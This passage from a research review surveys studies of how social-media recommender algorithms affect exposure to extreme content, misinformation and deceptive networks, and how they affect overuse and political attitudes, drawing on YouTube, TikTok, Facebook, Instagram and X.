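Several earlier audits found that bots blindly following recommendations received increasingly partisan videos. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, asked how a recommender could favour extreme content without driving people to watch it. They simulated 600 users and 600 items on five topics from far left to far right, with a recommender that suggested what similar users had consumed. When users who had started with one far-right item picked recommendations at random, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users picked according to their tastes, they consumed less extreme content than they would have if they had chosen from the whole catalogue.

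One possible explanation, from a model by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, is that extreme content is niche. A user who clicks at random drifts into it, but most people have little interest in it and skip it, and the recommender learns from their choices. The study measures amplification against what a user would choose from the full catalogue. For example, if far-right items make up 25% of the catalogue's total value to someone, they are amplified when they make up 50% of that person's viewing. By this standard, a feed can recommend more and more extreme content and still supply less of it than its keenest viewers want, which would reconcile the audits with the results from the counterfactual bots. The study uses only one set of parameters. Its model also holds users' tastes fixed, so it cannot test whether recommendations change them.

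*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) found, in offline tests on items with content warnings, that personalised recommenders amplified sensitive material least relative to each user's history. Ranking by popularity amplified it most in one dataset, and random selection amplified it most in the other.

### The newer studies of TikTok

TikTok's recommender has more control than YouTube's did in these experiments, because the main feed plays one video after another and viewers don't pick from a list. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), bots with assigned interests soon received more videos matching those interests, and the effect lasted. But the feed never stopped including other material. The study had no neutral accounts for comparison, because TikTok detected and removed them.

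Political feeds can become very one-sided. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained accounts to appear left-wing or right-wing. On average, 45% of the videos recommended to the left-wing accounts were left-leaning and 5% were right-leaning. For the right-wing accounts, 41% were right-leaning and 6% were left-leaning. This is a filter bubble by Jiang and colleagues' definition, but the accounts had searched for partisan sources such as Fox News, so the recommendations may have reflected those searches.

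*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) applies the method of identical copies to TikTok's mobile app. It "clones" accounts to give them the same history, then uses controls such as "Not Interested" on only some of them to isolate and measure how the feed responds to a user's instructions.

### Habit and self-control

People can also spend more time on a feed than they want to, even if their tastes haven't changed. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where use today increases the desire for use tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance. They tested for both in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

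To measure habit, they paid a random group $2.50 for each hour of use it cut over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. To measure self-control, they gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits that users mostly could not override at once. Using the tool was optional, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day.

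The 22 minutes understate the problem, because using less today also weakens the habit. Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a follow-up for policymakers, reports that the figure varied widely, from below 10 minutes for 22% of participants to above 100 minutes for 13%.

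The paid group's overall well-being score rose by a modest 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because concentration improved, with no significant change in happiness, depression or anxiety. People can overuse a platform and still be better off with it. The follow-up puts the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of the yearly value that a single platform provides to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

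These experiments did not change any ranking algorithm, so they cannot determine how much of the 31% is due to recommendations rather than messages from friends or convenience. But they do show a flaw in the data feeds learn from, because a ranker that treats viewing time as a sign of interest also counts minutes that people would have preferred to spend elsewhere.

Short-video feeds have grown enormously since 2020. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) found that usage records from short-video platforms follow patterns similar to those of substance abuse. Such records are less useful for separating compulsion from enjoyment than an experiment in which people choose their own limits. In March 2026, Meta and Google were found liable in the American case K.G.M. v. Meta for deliberately designing addictive platforms,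 but the finding does not show how common addiction is.

Interruptions seem to help some viewers. In a seven-day study on four short-video platforms, *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) compared a pop-up with visual or vibrating signals that grew stronger over about three and a half minutes of scrolling. People's responses depended on their capacity for self-regulation. In a laboratory experiment with 84 people, *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (Kim and Kim, 2026) periodically replaced the video with the viewer's live image, a selfie, their name or a black screen. These cues helped people stop watching. Participants most wanted to use the black screen, which was meant as a control, and some said they preferred their faint reflection in it to the camera image. But an intention expressed in a laboratory is weaker evidence than limits that people kept for 12 weeks on their own phones.

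## Whether algorithms give misinformation more reach

The audits of YouTube and TikTok described so far mostly recorded the politics or subject of recommended videos, and few checked whether the videos were accurate. To find out whether an algorithm gives misinformation more reach, researchers have to identify false or unreliable material, count how many people saw it, and compare that count with how many would have seen it under a different ranking. The best-known study of false news online took only the first of these steps.

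### How false news outruns true news

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, studied claims on Twitter that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. They looked for replies that linked to a fact-check, traced each reply back to the post it answered, and reconstructed that post's chain of retweets, called a cascade. The data covered about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people.

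True stories rarely spread to more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely spread to between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after accounting for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status. Removing accounts that appeared to be bots did not change the main results. Because fact-checkers might pick unusual stories, Vosoughi and colleagues also had three students rate 13,240 other cascades that no fact-checker had covered. The pattern in those cascades was nearly identical.

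False cascades were also deeper (they passed through more people in sequence) and broader. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, showed that these differences in shape follow from the difference in size. They could not tell true and false cascades apart when both had reached the same number of people. Their method can detect real differences in shape, since it still found some between cascades of videos, images, news and petitions. True and false news seem to spread in much the same way, except that people pass false news on at a higher rate.

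A simple model shows how one difference can produce the others. Suppose each share of a story leads on average to R further shares, where R is 0.5 for a true story and 0.85, or 70% higher, for a false one. The average cascade contains 1/(1 − R) shares, which is 2 for the true story and about 6.7 for the false one. The average number of shares at the tenth step is R¹⁰, which is about 0.001 for the true story and 0.2 for the false one, a ratio of about 200.

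Now suppose the number of further shares follows a Poisson distribution, a common choice for counts of independent events. If a cascade has n shares, and share i leads directly to dᵢ others, the probability of that exact cascade is

e^(−nR) × R^(n−1) / (d₁! × d₂! × … × dₙ!)

Changing R multiplies the probability of every cascade of size n by the same factor, so R affects how large cascades become but not the shape of a cascade of a given size. According to Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander concluded that restraining accounts with huge followings or flagging long chains of shares would slow true and false news equally.

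Neither study isolates the algorithm, because R combines two things:

R = v × s

Here v is the average number of people who see each share, and s is the chance that a viewer passes it on. If 100 people see each share and 0.5% of them pass it on, R is 0.5. R would rise to 0.85 if 0.85% of viewers passed the story on, which would reflect people's behavior, or if the platform showed each share to 170 people, which could result from a ranking algorithm. Vosoughi and colleagues had counts of retweets and followers but not of views, so they could not separate these two causes.

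People were probably the main cause. Twitter showed posts in chronological order until it introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, so most of the study period came before engagement-based ranking. Vosoughi and colleagues also found that false stories were more novel than true ones, compared with what users had seen in the previous 60 days. Replies to false stories expressed more surprise and disgust. They do not claim that novelty caused the retweets. A ranker trained to predict retweets could still add to a human preference for false news by raising v for whatever has a high s.

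### Counting views on Twitter

Twitter made view counts available to researchers in January 2023. *Evaluating Twitter's algorithmic amplification of low-credibility content* (Corsi, 2024) used them to examine whether the platform's algorithm gave such content more reach. The study collected about 2.7 million English-language posts on COVID-19 and climate change from two weeks of that month. About 88,000 linked to low-credibility sources and 188,000 to high-credibility ones.

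Corsi sorted the posts into 16 groups, using four levels of engagement and four levels of followers, and compared low-credibility and high-credibility sources within these groups. In 1,000 random resamples, low-credibility posts received on average 19.2% more impressions than high-credibility posts on COVID-19 and 95.8% more on climate change. They received more impressions in 84.4% of the COVID-19 samples and 97.9% of the climate samples. Most of the difference came from posts in the top group for both engagement and followers, where low-credibility posts led by 30% on COVID-19 and 129% on climate change. The lead was also larger for posts with toxic language and for accounts with the old verification badge, which Twitter used to give to prominent users.

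These numbers are hard to interpret because engagement depends on views. Suppose a feed ignores credibility, and 1 in 50 viewers reacts to a mainstream post but only 1 in 60 to a low-credibility one. A mainstream post with 100 reactions has then had 5,000 views, and a low-credibility post with 100 reactions has had 6,000. Comparing posts with equal engagement therefore shows a 20% gap in views, about the size of the COVID-19 result, even though the algorithm favours neither kind of post. Corsi acknowledges that engagement, followers and impressions influence each other. The four levels are also broad, so the top one can include moderately popular posts and extremely popular ones.

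Li and Gao found that low-credibility posts on X had fewer impressions on average, but they did not adjust that average for followers, so their finding does not contradict Corsi's. A low-credibility post can get fewer impressions than the average mainstream post and still get more than a mainstream post that has the same engagement and comes from an account with the same number of followers.

Science Feedback's *An unfair (algorithmic?) advantage* has the same ambiguity. It studied other platforms before the 2024 European Parliament elections, tracking 195 accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram from January to mid-June. Low-credibility accounts received significantly more engagement or views per post than high-credibility accounts after adjusting for follower count. Unlike Corsi, Science Feedback did not have to match posts on engagement, which avoids the problem in the last example.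 But the advantage could come from recommendations, more active followers or posts that people like to share.

### Two feeds for the same person

Comparing a user's ranked feed with the same user's chronological feed removes differences between audiences. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues made this comparison in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), using feeds that Milli and colleagues collected from 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They selected 188 right-leaning participants and 188 similar left-leaning ones and, for each account, counted how many of the 376 had it in their feeds.

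Elon Musk's account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. The ten most widespread accounts in the chronological feeds included six news organisations, among them the *New York Times*, the Associated Press, CNN and Fox News. None of the six was in the top ten for the ranked feeds, where mostly political commentators, meme accounts and the like replaced them. On a scale from 0, where all accounts reach equally many people, to 1, where a single account dominates, the concentration of exposure was 0.24 in the chronological feeds and 0.46 in the ranked ones.

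Ranking made right-leaning accounts more visible to Democratic, Republican and independent participants alike. The advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, the account's verification status, and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it. Accounts with the old verification badge lost visibility overall. This is compatible with Corsi's result, which compared low- and high-credibility posts only among badge holders.

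Efstratiou and colleagues did not rate accuracy, so their study cannot establish whether a feed with less of the Associated Press and more anonymous commentary contained more falsehoods, though it may well have. Their results also come from a period of upheaval at the company, a month before it published its code. They cite a later audit of X that also examined political leaning rather than accuracy. In that audit, run with 120 sock puppets during the 2024 US election, right-leaning accounts again benefited most from exposure to people who did not follow them.

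### What one fresh account can show

Journalists often test a feed by opening a new account. In *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* (November 2026), Harrison Dupré described opening a new account and searching for words such as "synagogue" and "rabbi". The results mixed posts about Jewish culture with hateful memes and conspiracy theories. Harrison Dupré opened some of the hateful posts and looked through the accounts behind them, without liking or following anything. Antisemitic conspiracy theories appeared in the main feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. Meta replied that creating an account to engage with such content was "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case".

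The test is good evidence that Instagram can quickly recommend material that its own rules forbid, but it is little evidence of what most people see. One positive result in one attempt is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100% among such accounts. No second account made the same searches without opening the hateful posts, so the effect of the searches cannot be separated from the effect of opening the posts. On a new account, ten taps on conspiracy posts may be all the data the system has, whereas they would be a small part of an ordinary user's years of records. A reporter whose test turned up only harmless posts would also be unlikely to write an article about it.

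Typical exposure also depends on how many people behave as the test account did. Suppose hateful material makes up 80% of the feed for 1 user in 1,000 and 0.1% for everyone else. The average across users is about 0.18%, but someone who tested only the first kind of account would report 80%. That small group would still account for 44% of all exposure, which is a reason to study it. Audits with many accounts, including controls, can estimate how the feed responds to a given behaviour, but researchers need data from real users to find out how common that behaviour is.

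### The Facebook experiment and the emergency measures

Meta and outside academics collected such data around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), reports an experiment that ran from 24 September to 23 December. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). A randomly chosen group received a chronological feed, and the others kept the usual ranked one.

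On both platforms, the chronological feed contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Switching to the chronological feed did not measurably change people's political attitudes. Guess and colleagues concluded that social media algorithms "may not be the root cause" of trends such as growing polarisation.

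People with the chronological feed also used Facebook less. NYU CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about 79% as much time as the ranked group (1.37/1.73). If people saw posts in proportion to their time on the platform, the chronological group's total exposure to untrustworthy content still rose by about a third (1.69 × 0.79 = 1.34).

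In September 2024 *Science* published a challenge to the experiment, which had appeared in the same journal. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed during the experiment, as temporary emergency measures to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. The ranked feed was the comparison group, so the experiment had partly measured the difference between a chronological feed and a ranked feed altered to show less untrustworthy news. Guess and colleagues had not reported the changes.

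To estimate the effect of the emergency measures, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of view counts for widely shared links. They classified more than a thousand news sources by their ratings for factual reporting. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. They concluded that the measures could explain a considerable part of the difference in the experiment.

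The journal's editors agreed that readers needed a warning, and they wrote an editorial to make it more prominent than a letter below the paper, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which quotes the *Wall Street Journal*. Courthouse News reported that the original authors replied with a letter. Their paper had already warned that the results might have been different if the study had used another ranking system instead of the chronological feed, but this did not address the criticism, which was about changes to the ordinary feed.

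A rough calculation suggests that the criticism weakens the Facebook result but does not reverse it. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the ranked feed was 59. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% for the whole experiment, it would have been 59/0.76, or about 78, without them. If they applied only from 3 November, they covered 51 of the 91 days, and the share without them would have been about 68. Either way, it would still have been lower than in the chronological feed. To account for the whole difference, the measures would have had to cut the share by 41% throughout, or by 73% from 3 November.

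Those larger cuts cannot be ruled out. Bagchi and colleagues compared one period with another, without a control group, and suggest that a surge of false claims about the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect. But interest in the election results also surged, which may have sent people to mainstream news and made the measures look more effective than they were. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted every post by users who had two or more reports against them. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Meta has not published the timing and exact effects of most of the 63 changes.

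Both sides' evidence suggests that ranking can reduce exposure to misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues see this as a reason to keep emergency ranking measures in place outside election periods. They cite some Facebook employees who said the company withdrew the measures for the sake of growth. The two sides disagree about whether Facebook's ordinary ranking, without emergency measures, also reduced exposure, and the experiment cannot settle that for any year other than the one it studied.

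Like other field experiments, this one could not isolate its participants, so someone with a chronological feed still received posts that friends had found in ranked feeds and shared. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomised trials are suited to studying outcomes for independent individuals, but not effects that emerge from interactions across a whole network.

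Simulations can change the ranking for every user, but their results depend on assumptions. Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) simulated 200 users and several recommenders in *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation*. On average, 47.6% of users were engaging with false content when the system recommended whatever was popular, compared with 40.5% for random recommendations and 26.3% for recommendations based on each user's interests. False items started with 1.5 times the engagement of true ones, so ranking by popularity favoured them, as expected. The more useful result is that, with the same users and posts, an algorithm can raise or lower exposure to false content depending on how it selects recommendations.

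### Reshares by ordinary users

Organised deception accounts for some of the reach of misleading material. In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 49 networks that targeted the United States on Facebook and Instagram between June 2020 and February 2021. Meta identified the networks then or in the following months. Their members coordinated their activity and misled people about who they were. Thirteen networks had strategic aims, such as manipulating public debate, and the other 36 had financial ones. Their posts were not necessarily false, so the study's figures measure exposure to deceptive accounts rather than to misinformation.

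The networks reached 37 million American adults on Facebook, about 15% of active users, and 3 million on Instagram. Three networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached. Rally Forge, a US marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA, ran one of them using fake profiles of Americans from many backgrounds. A group in Kosovo ran another, using a hijacked comedy page and six fake accounts to post memes and links to copies of Fox News articles.

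Rally Forge's accounts reached only 1.3 million people directly. About 13 million, including most of those 1.3 million, saw its posts because users with no connection to the network reshared them. Across all the networks, 5.67% of the Facebook users who saw this material, or about 2 million people, reshared it. Most of them presumably didn't know what they were sharing.

Appel and colleagues also used the 2020 experiments to test whether ranking contributed. People with a chronological feed, or with a feed that left out reshared posts, saw less from the deceptive networks than people with the ordinary ranked feed. The chronological feed had the opposite effect on exposure to untrustworthy sources. But both changes also made people use Facebook less. Too few participants had encountered the networks to show whether exposure fell by more than overall use, so the result is only weak evidence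 that ranking helped these networks.

The 37 million figure makes exposure look greater than it was. The average viewer on Facebook saw fewer than five posts from the networks in eight months. Among study participants who saw any in the 41 days before the election, these posts made up 0.3% of the political posts they viewed. Exposure was very uneven, with 1% of active users receiving 55% of all views. They had about 38 views each, compared with about 2 for each of the other 34 million people. The data came from Meta and cover only networks it caught, so the true totals are probably higher.

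People who saw posts from two of the networks were worse at telling true from false information and more likely to click on partisan news. These associations largely disappeared after Appel and colleagues adjusted for what the users were like beforehand. They warn against treating either result as evidence for or against an effect of exposure.

### Outrage and demand

Outrage is one reason people reshare such material. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin et al., 2024) analysed about a million links on Facebook and 44,500 posts on Twitter, and included experiments. Links from misinformation sources provoked more outrage than links from trustworthy ones, and outrage encouraged sharing of misinformation at least as strongly as sharing of trustworthy news. People were also more willing to share outrageous headlines without reading the article. In the earlier formula,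 outrage raises s, the chance that a viewer shares a story, and it also raises v if the ranker rewards the angry replies discussed earlier.

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) put more weight on demand. In a review in *Nature*, they argue that exposure to false and extreme content is low for most people and concentrated in a small group who already hold extreme views and look for it. Facebook said that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but according to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton, those posts made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their feeds. David Rothschild, who co-wrote the review, says that "algorithms reflect demand" and that demand seems to be the bigger problem.

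The evidence for concentration is strong, and the heavy users in Appel and colleagues' data fit it. The claim about causes is weaker. A feed that learns someone likes conspiracy theories and shows them more is responding to demand, but it may also supply far more than that person would have found alone. The review also relied in part on the Facebook experiment, and Bagchi and colleagues cite the review as an example of how the paper on that experiment misled readers. Most of the people Rally Forge reached had not chosen to follow its accounts.

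Most of the research in the review comes from the United States and other Western countries. The review recommends that platforms measure exposure at the extremes as well as on average, and that they do so in the Global South and authoritarian countries, where moderation may be weaker. It also acknowledges that rare misinformation can have a large impact. A false rumour that circulated for two days would barely change an average taken over months, even if it contributed to violence.

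### The Southport riots

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Posts on X soon gave a false name for the attacker and said he was an asylum seeker who had recently arrived by boat. He was in fact born in Cardiff. A riot broke out in Southport the next evening, and unrest spread to other towns and cities over the following week.

After an inquiry, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* in July 2025. The committee concluded that recommendation algorithms had amplified misleading and hateful posts, and that social media companies' business models had endangered the public by encouraging the spread of such posts.

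The measurements behind this conclusion are mostly counts. According to the committee's report, false or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. This is strong evidence of wide exposure, although one person can account for many impressions. It does not measure amplification, because there is no comparable figure for another ranking. People were searching for news about a shocking crime before the police had released many details, so the claims would have spread to some extent under any ranking.

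More direct evidence came from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism. It found that X had listed the false name among its trending topics in the UK, and that TikTok had suggested it to people who searched for information about the attack. The platforms' software therefore showed the name to people who may not have been looking for it. The finding does not establish how many people learned the name that way, or how many of them joined a riot. To measure the algorithms' contribution, researchers would need X's and TikTok's records of where each view came from, and an estimate of what users would have seen under another ranking.

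### Results by platform and comparison

The studies compare different things, so they disagree less than their headlines suggest. In the table, "higher" means the first item in each comparison had more exposure than the second.

| Platform and period | Comparison | Measure | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2006–2017 (Vosoughi and colleagues) | False and true stories | Retweets | Higher, but the algorithm's part is unknown |
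| Twitter, January 2023 (Corsi) | Low- and high-credibility posts with similar engagement and followers | Impressions | Higher, by 19% (COVID-19) and 96% (climate) |
| Twitter, February 2023 (Efstratiou and colleagues) | Ranked and chronological feeds of the same users | Visibility of political accounts | Higher for right-leaning and agitating accounts; accuracy not measured |
| YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, 2024 (Science Feedback) | Low- and high-credibility accounts, adjusted for followers | Engagement or views per post | Higher, but the algorithm's part is unknown |
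| Facebook, late 2020 (Guess and colleagues) | Ranked and chronological feeds, assigned at random | Share of content from untrustworthy sources | Lower, by 41%, with emergency measures in force for part of the time |
| Instagram, late 2020 (Guess and colleagues) | Ranked and chronological feeds, assigned at random | Untrustworthy content | Lower |
| Facebook, 2020–2021 (Bagchi and colleagues) | The months after the election and the surrounding months | Untrustworthy sources' share of news views | Lower, by 24% |
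| Facebook, late 2020 (Appel and colleagues) | Ranked and chronological feeds, assigned at random | Exposure to deceptive networks | Higher, but unclear after accounting for total use |
| Instagram, November 2026 (Harrison Dupré) | None (one new account) | Hateful and conspiratorial posts in the feed | Cannot be determined |

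## What algorithmic exposure does to beliefs and attitudes

Two large experiments seem to conflict on whether exposure changes people's minds. On Facebook and Instagram, removing untrustworthy sources from people's feeds for three months had no measurable effect on what they believed. On X, switching on the ranking algorithm moved users' political opinions to the right in seven weeks.

### Three months without untrustworthy sources

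*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiment, which came from the same collaboration between Meta and outside academics as the chronological-feed study by Guess and colleagues. The researchers began by measuring how often all active American adults on the two platforms saw untrustworthy sources. They counted a page, group, website or Instagram account as untrustworthy if Meta had given it at least two strikes for content that fact-checkers rated as misinformation.

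Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), a trade-press report on the paper. Exposure was uneven. On Facebook, 23% of users, or 53 million accounts, received about 80% of it, so the average person in this group saw about 13 times as much as the average person outside it. On Instagram, 11% of users received 80%, a ratio of about 32 to 1. For the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, untrustworthy sources made up at least 14% of what they saw.

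Most of this content came from sources people had chosen to follow, and less came from recommendations or reshares. Rally Forge's deceptive network, by contrast, reached most of its audience through reshares.

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Meta removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Exposure to such posts in those feeds fell by about 70%. Average daily views fell by less, about 54% on each platform, presumably because people also came across such posts outside the filtered feeds. Users saw 2.6 a day instead of 5.6 on Facebook, and 10.6 instead of 22.9 on Instagram. The researchers had registered ten outcomes for each platform in advance, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarisation and trust in the media. None changed measurably, even among people who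 had seen a lot of this content before the experiment.

Magdalena Wojcieszak, a co-author, suggests in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that people who encounter such content already hold strong opinions and may look for material that reinforces them. The large share from followed sources fits this explanation. But if it is right, the experiment came too late to detect whether earlier exposure had helped form those opinions.

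### How much the experiment could detect

Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, calls the study good science but worries that platforms will use it to justify less moderation. He points out that "untrustworthy" here means that Meta's fact-checking partners had caught the source posting misinformation at least twice. The partners published roughly 300 fact-checks about the United States in January 2020. Software matched verdicts like these to other posts and labelled about 180 million pieces of content over the year. Any source caught fewer than two times counted as trustworthy, however misleading its posts were. The 1.1% therefore measures only exposure to sources caught at least twice, and the share of misleading content in people's feeds could have been much higher.

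The comparison group did not have Facebook's ordinary feed either, because Meta's emergency election measures reduced untrustworthy content for everyone from early November.

The change to people's feeds was also small. Over 91 days, the experiment removed about three of the roughly 250 posts the average Facebook user viewed each day. On Instagram, it removed about 12 of 1,050 posts a day.

Rizoiu notes that the estimates are less precise for the heaviest consumers, who lost many more posts. By a rough calculation, the most exposed 2.5% would have numbered about 400, or 200 in each half of the experiment, if the participants resembled the wider population. With groups of that size, the difference between them on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points, so an effect of five points would probably have gone unnoticed.

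Twelve of the 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, although the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text. The collaboration's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission". Nobody can repeat the experiment in the United States, because the strikes depended on third-party fact-checking, which Meta has since ended there. The researchers warn that exposure to falsehoods could now increase considerably.

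The experiment is strong evidence that removing a few posts a day from known offenders does not quickly change most people's beliefs. It is much weaker evidence about misleading posts that nobody flagged and about exposure over many years.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports research done without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological feed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 3,759 had previously used the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one. The researchers could therefore run two experiments, turning the algorithm on for some of the chronological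 users and off for some of the ranked-feed users.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For opinions, a positive number means a more conservative answer.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All opinions on policy and current events | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
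| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except partisanship and affective polarisation, while switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome. About 25% of people who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The changes seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

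These are political opinions rather than factual beliefs. A person can become more worried about crime without believing anything false, so the experiment does not show that X's algorithm misinformed anyone.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. The ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts than the chronological feed. News organisations' share of posts fell from 27% in the chronological feed to 11% in the ranked feed, while political activists' share rose from about 22% to 27%. Efstratiou and colleagues had found that commentators similarly replaced news organisations in feeds from a few months earlier.

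The algorithm also changed whom people followed. By the end, 11.7% of the people who had switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The increase in followed political activists came entirely from conservative ones. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change whom they followed.

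### Why switching off may not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues propose that these follows explain the difference between the two experiments. Once the algorithm has led someone to follow a conservative activist, that activist's posts also appear in the chronological feed, so the person would still see them after switching back. Posts from conservative accounts made up about 24% of the chronological feeds of participants who had switched the algorithm on, compared with about 15% for those who had not. Few people supplied these data, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 to 15.5 percentage points, around an estimate of 9.

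This mechanism could also reconcile the result with the Facebook experiment by Guess and colleagues. Most of its participants had presumably used a ranked feed for years, so the algorithm had already influenced which accounts they followed, and switching to a chronological feed could not undo that. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the switch reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources only from 53.7% to 48.1%.

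The explanation fits the experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues less well. Followed sources supplied most of the untrustworthy content, so cutting that content by 70% must have removed many of their posts. For earlier exposure to explain the null result, the beliefs themselves would have to persist after the posts were gone. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

A rival explanation is that the two groups of X users differed from the start. The ranked feed was the default, so anyone on the chronological feed had chosen it. These users were more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control, which might lead people who had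 turned the algorithm off to react differently when a researcher turned it back on.

Chance is a less likely explanation. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the overall opinion score would have fallen by about 0.12 standard deviations in the second experiment. Instead it rose by 0.017, and the published P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06.

No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the lasting effect on opinions is inferred from two separate groups. A better test would switch it on for everyone, wait, and then switch it off for a random half. The results also come from one platform in one summer, a year before its owner, Elon Musk, publicly endorsed Trump.

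*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) provides separate evidence that following new accounts can change opinions. During the 2024 US election campaign, the researchers used paid quizzes to encourage young adults to follow five video creators matched to their interests. Following progressive creators moved participants' policy attitudes to the left and increased their political engagement. Another group followed non-political creators, which helped separate the effect of the content from the effect of more time on social media. The quizzes gave participants a reason to pay attention, so an ordinary follow probably has a smaller effect.

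### Hostile posts and hostile feelings

Neither switch on X changed affective polarisation, but a more targeted change to the same platform did. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's For You feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarising and made up about 10.6% of the average feed.

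The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension changed the feeds only in the last seven. In one part, with 727 participants, the extension moved polarising posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which cut exposure by 91%. In the other part, with 529 participants, it added polarising posts that matched the user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. All participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

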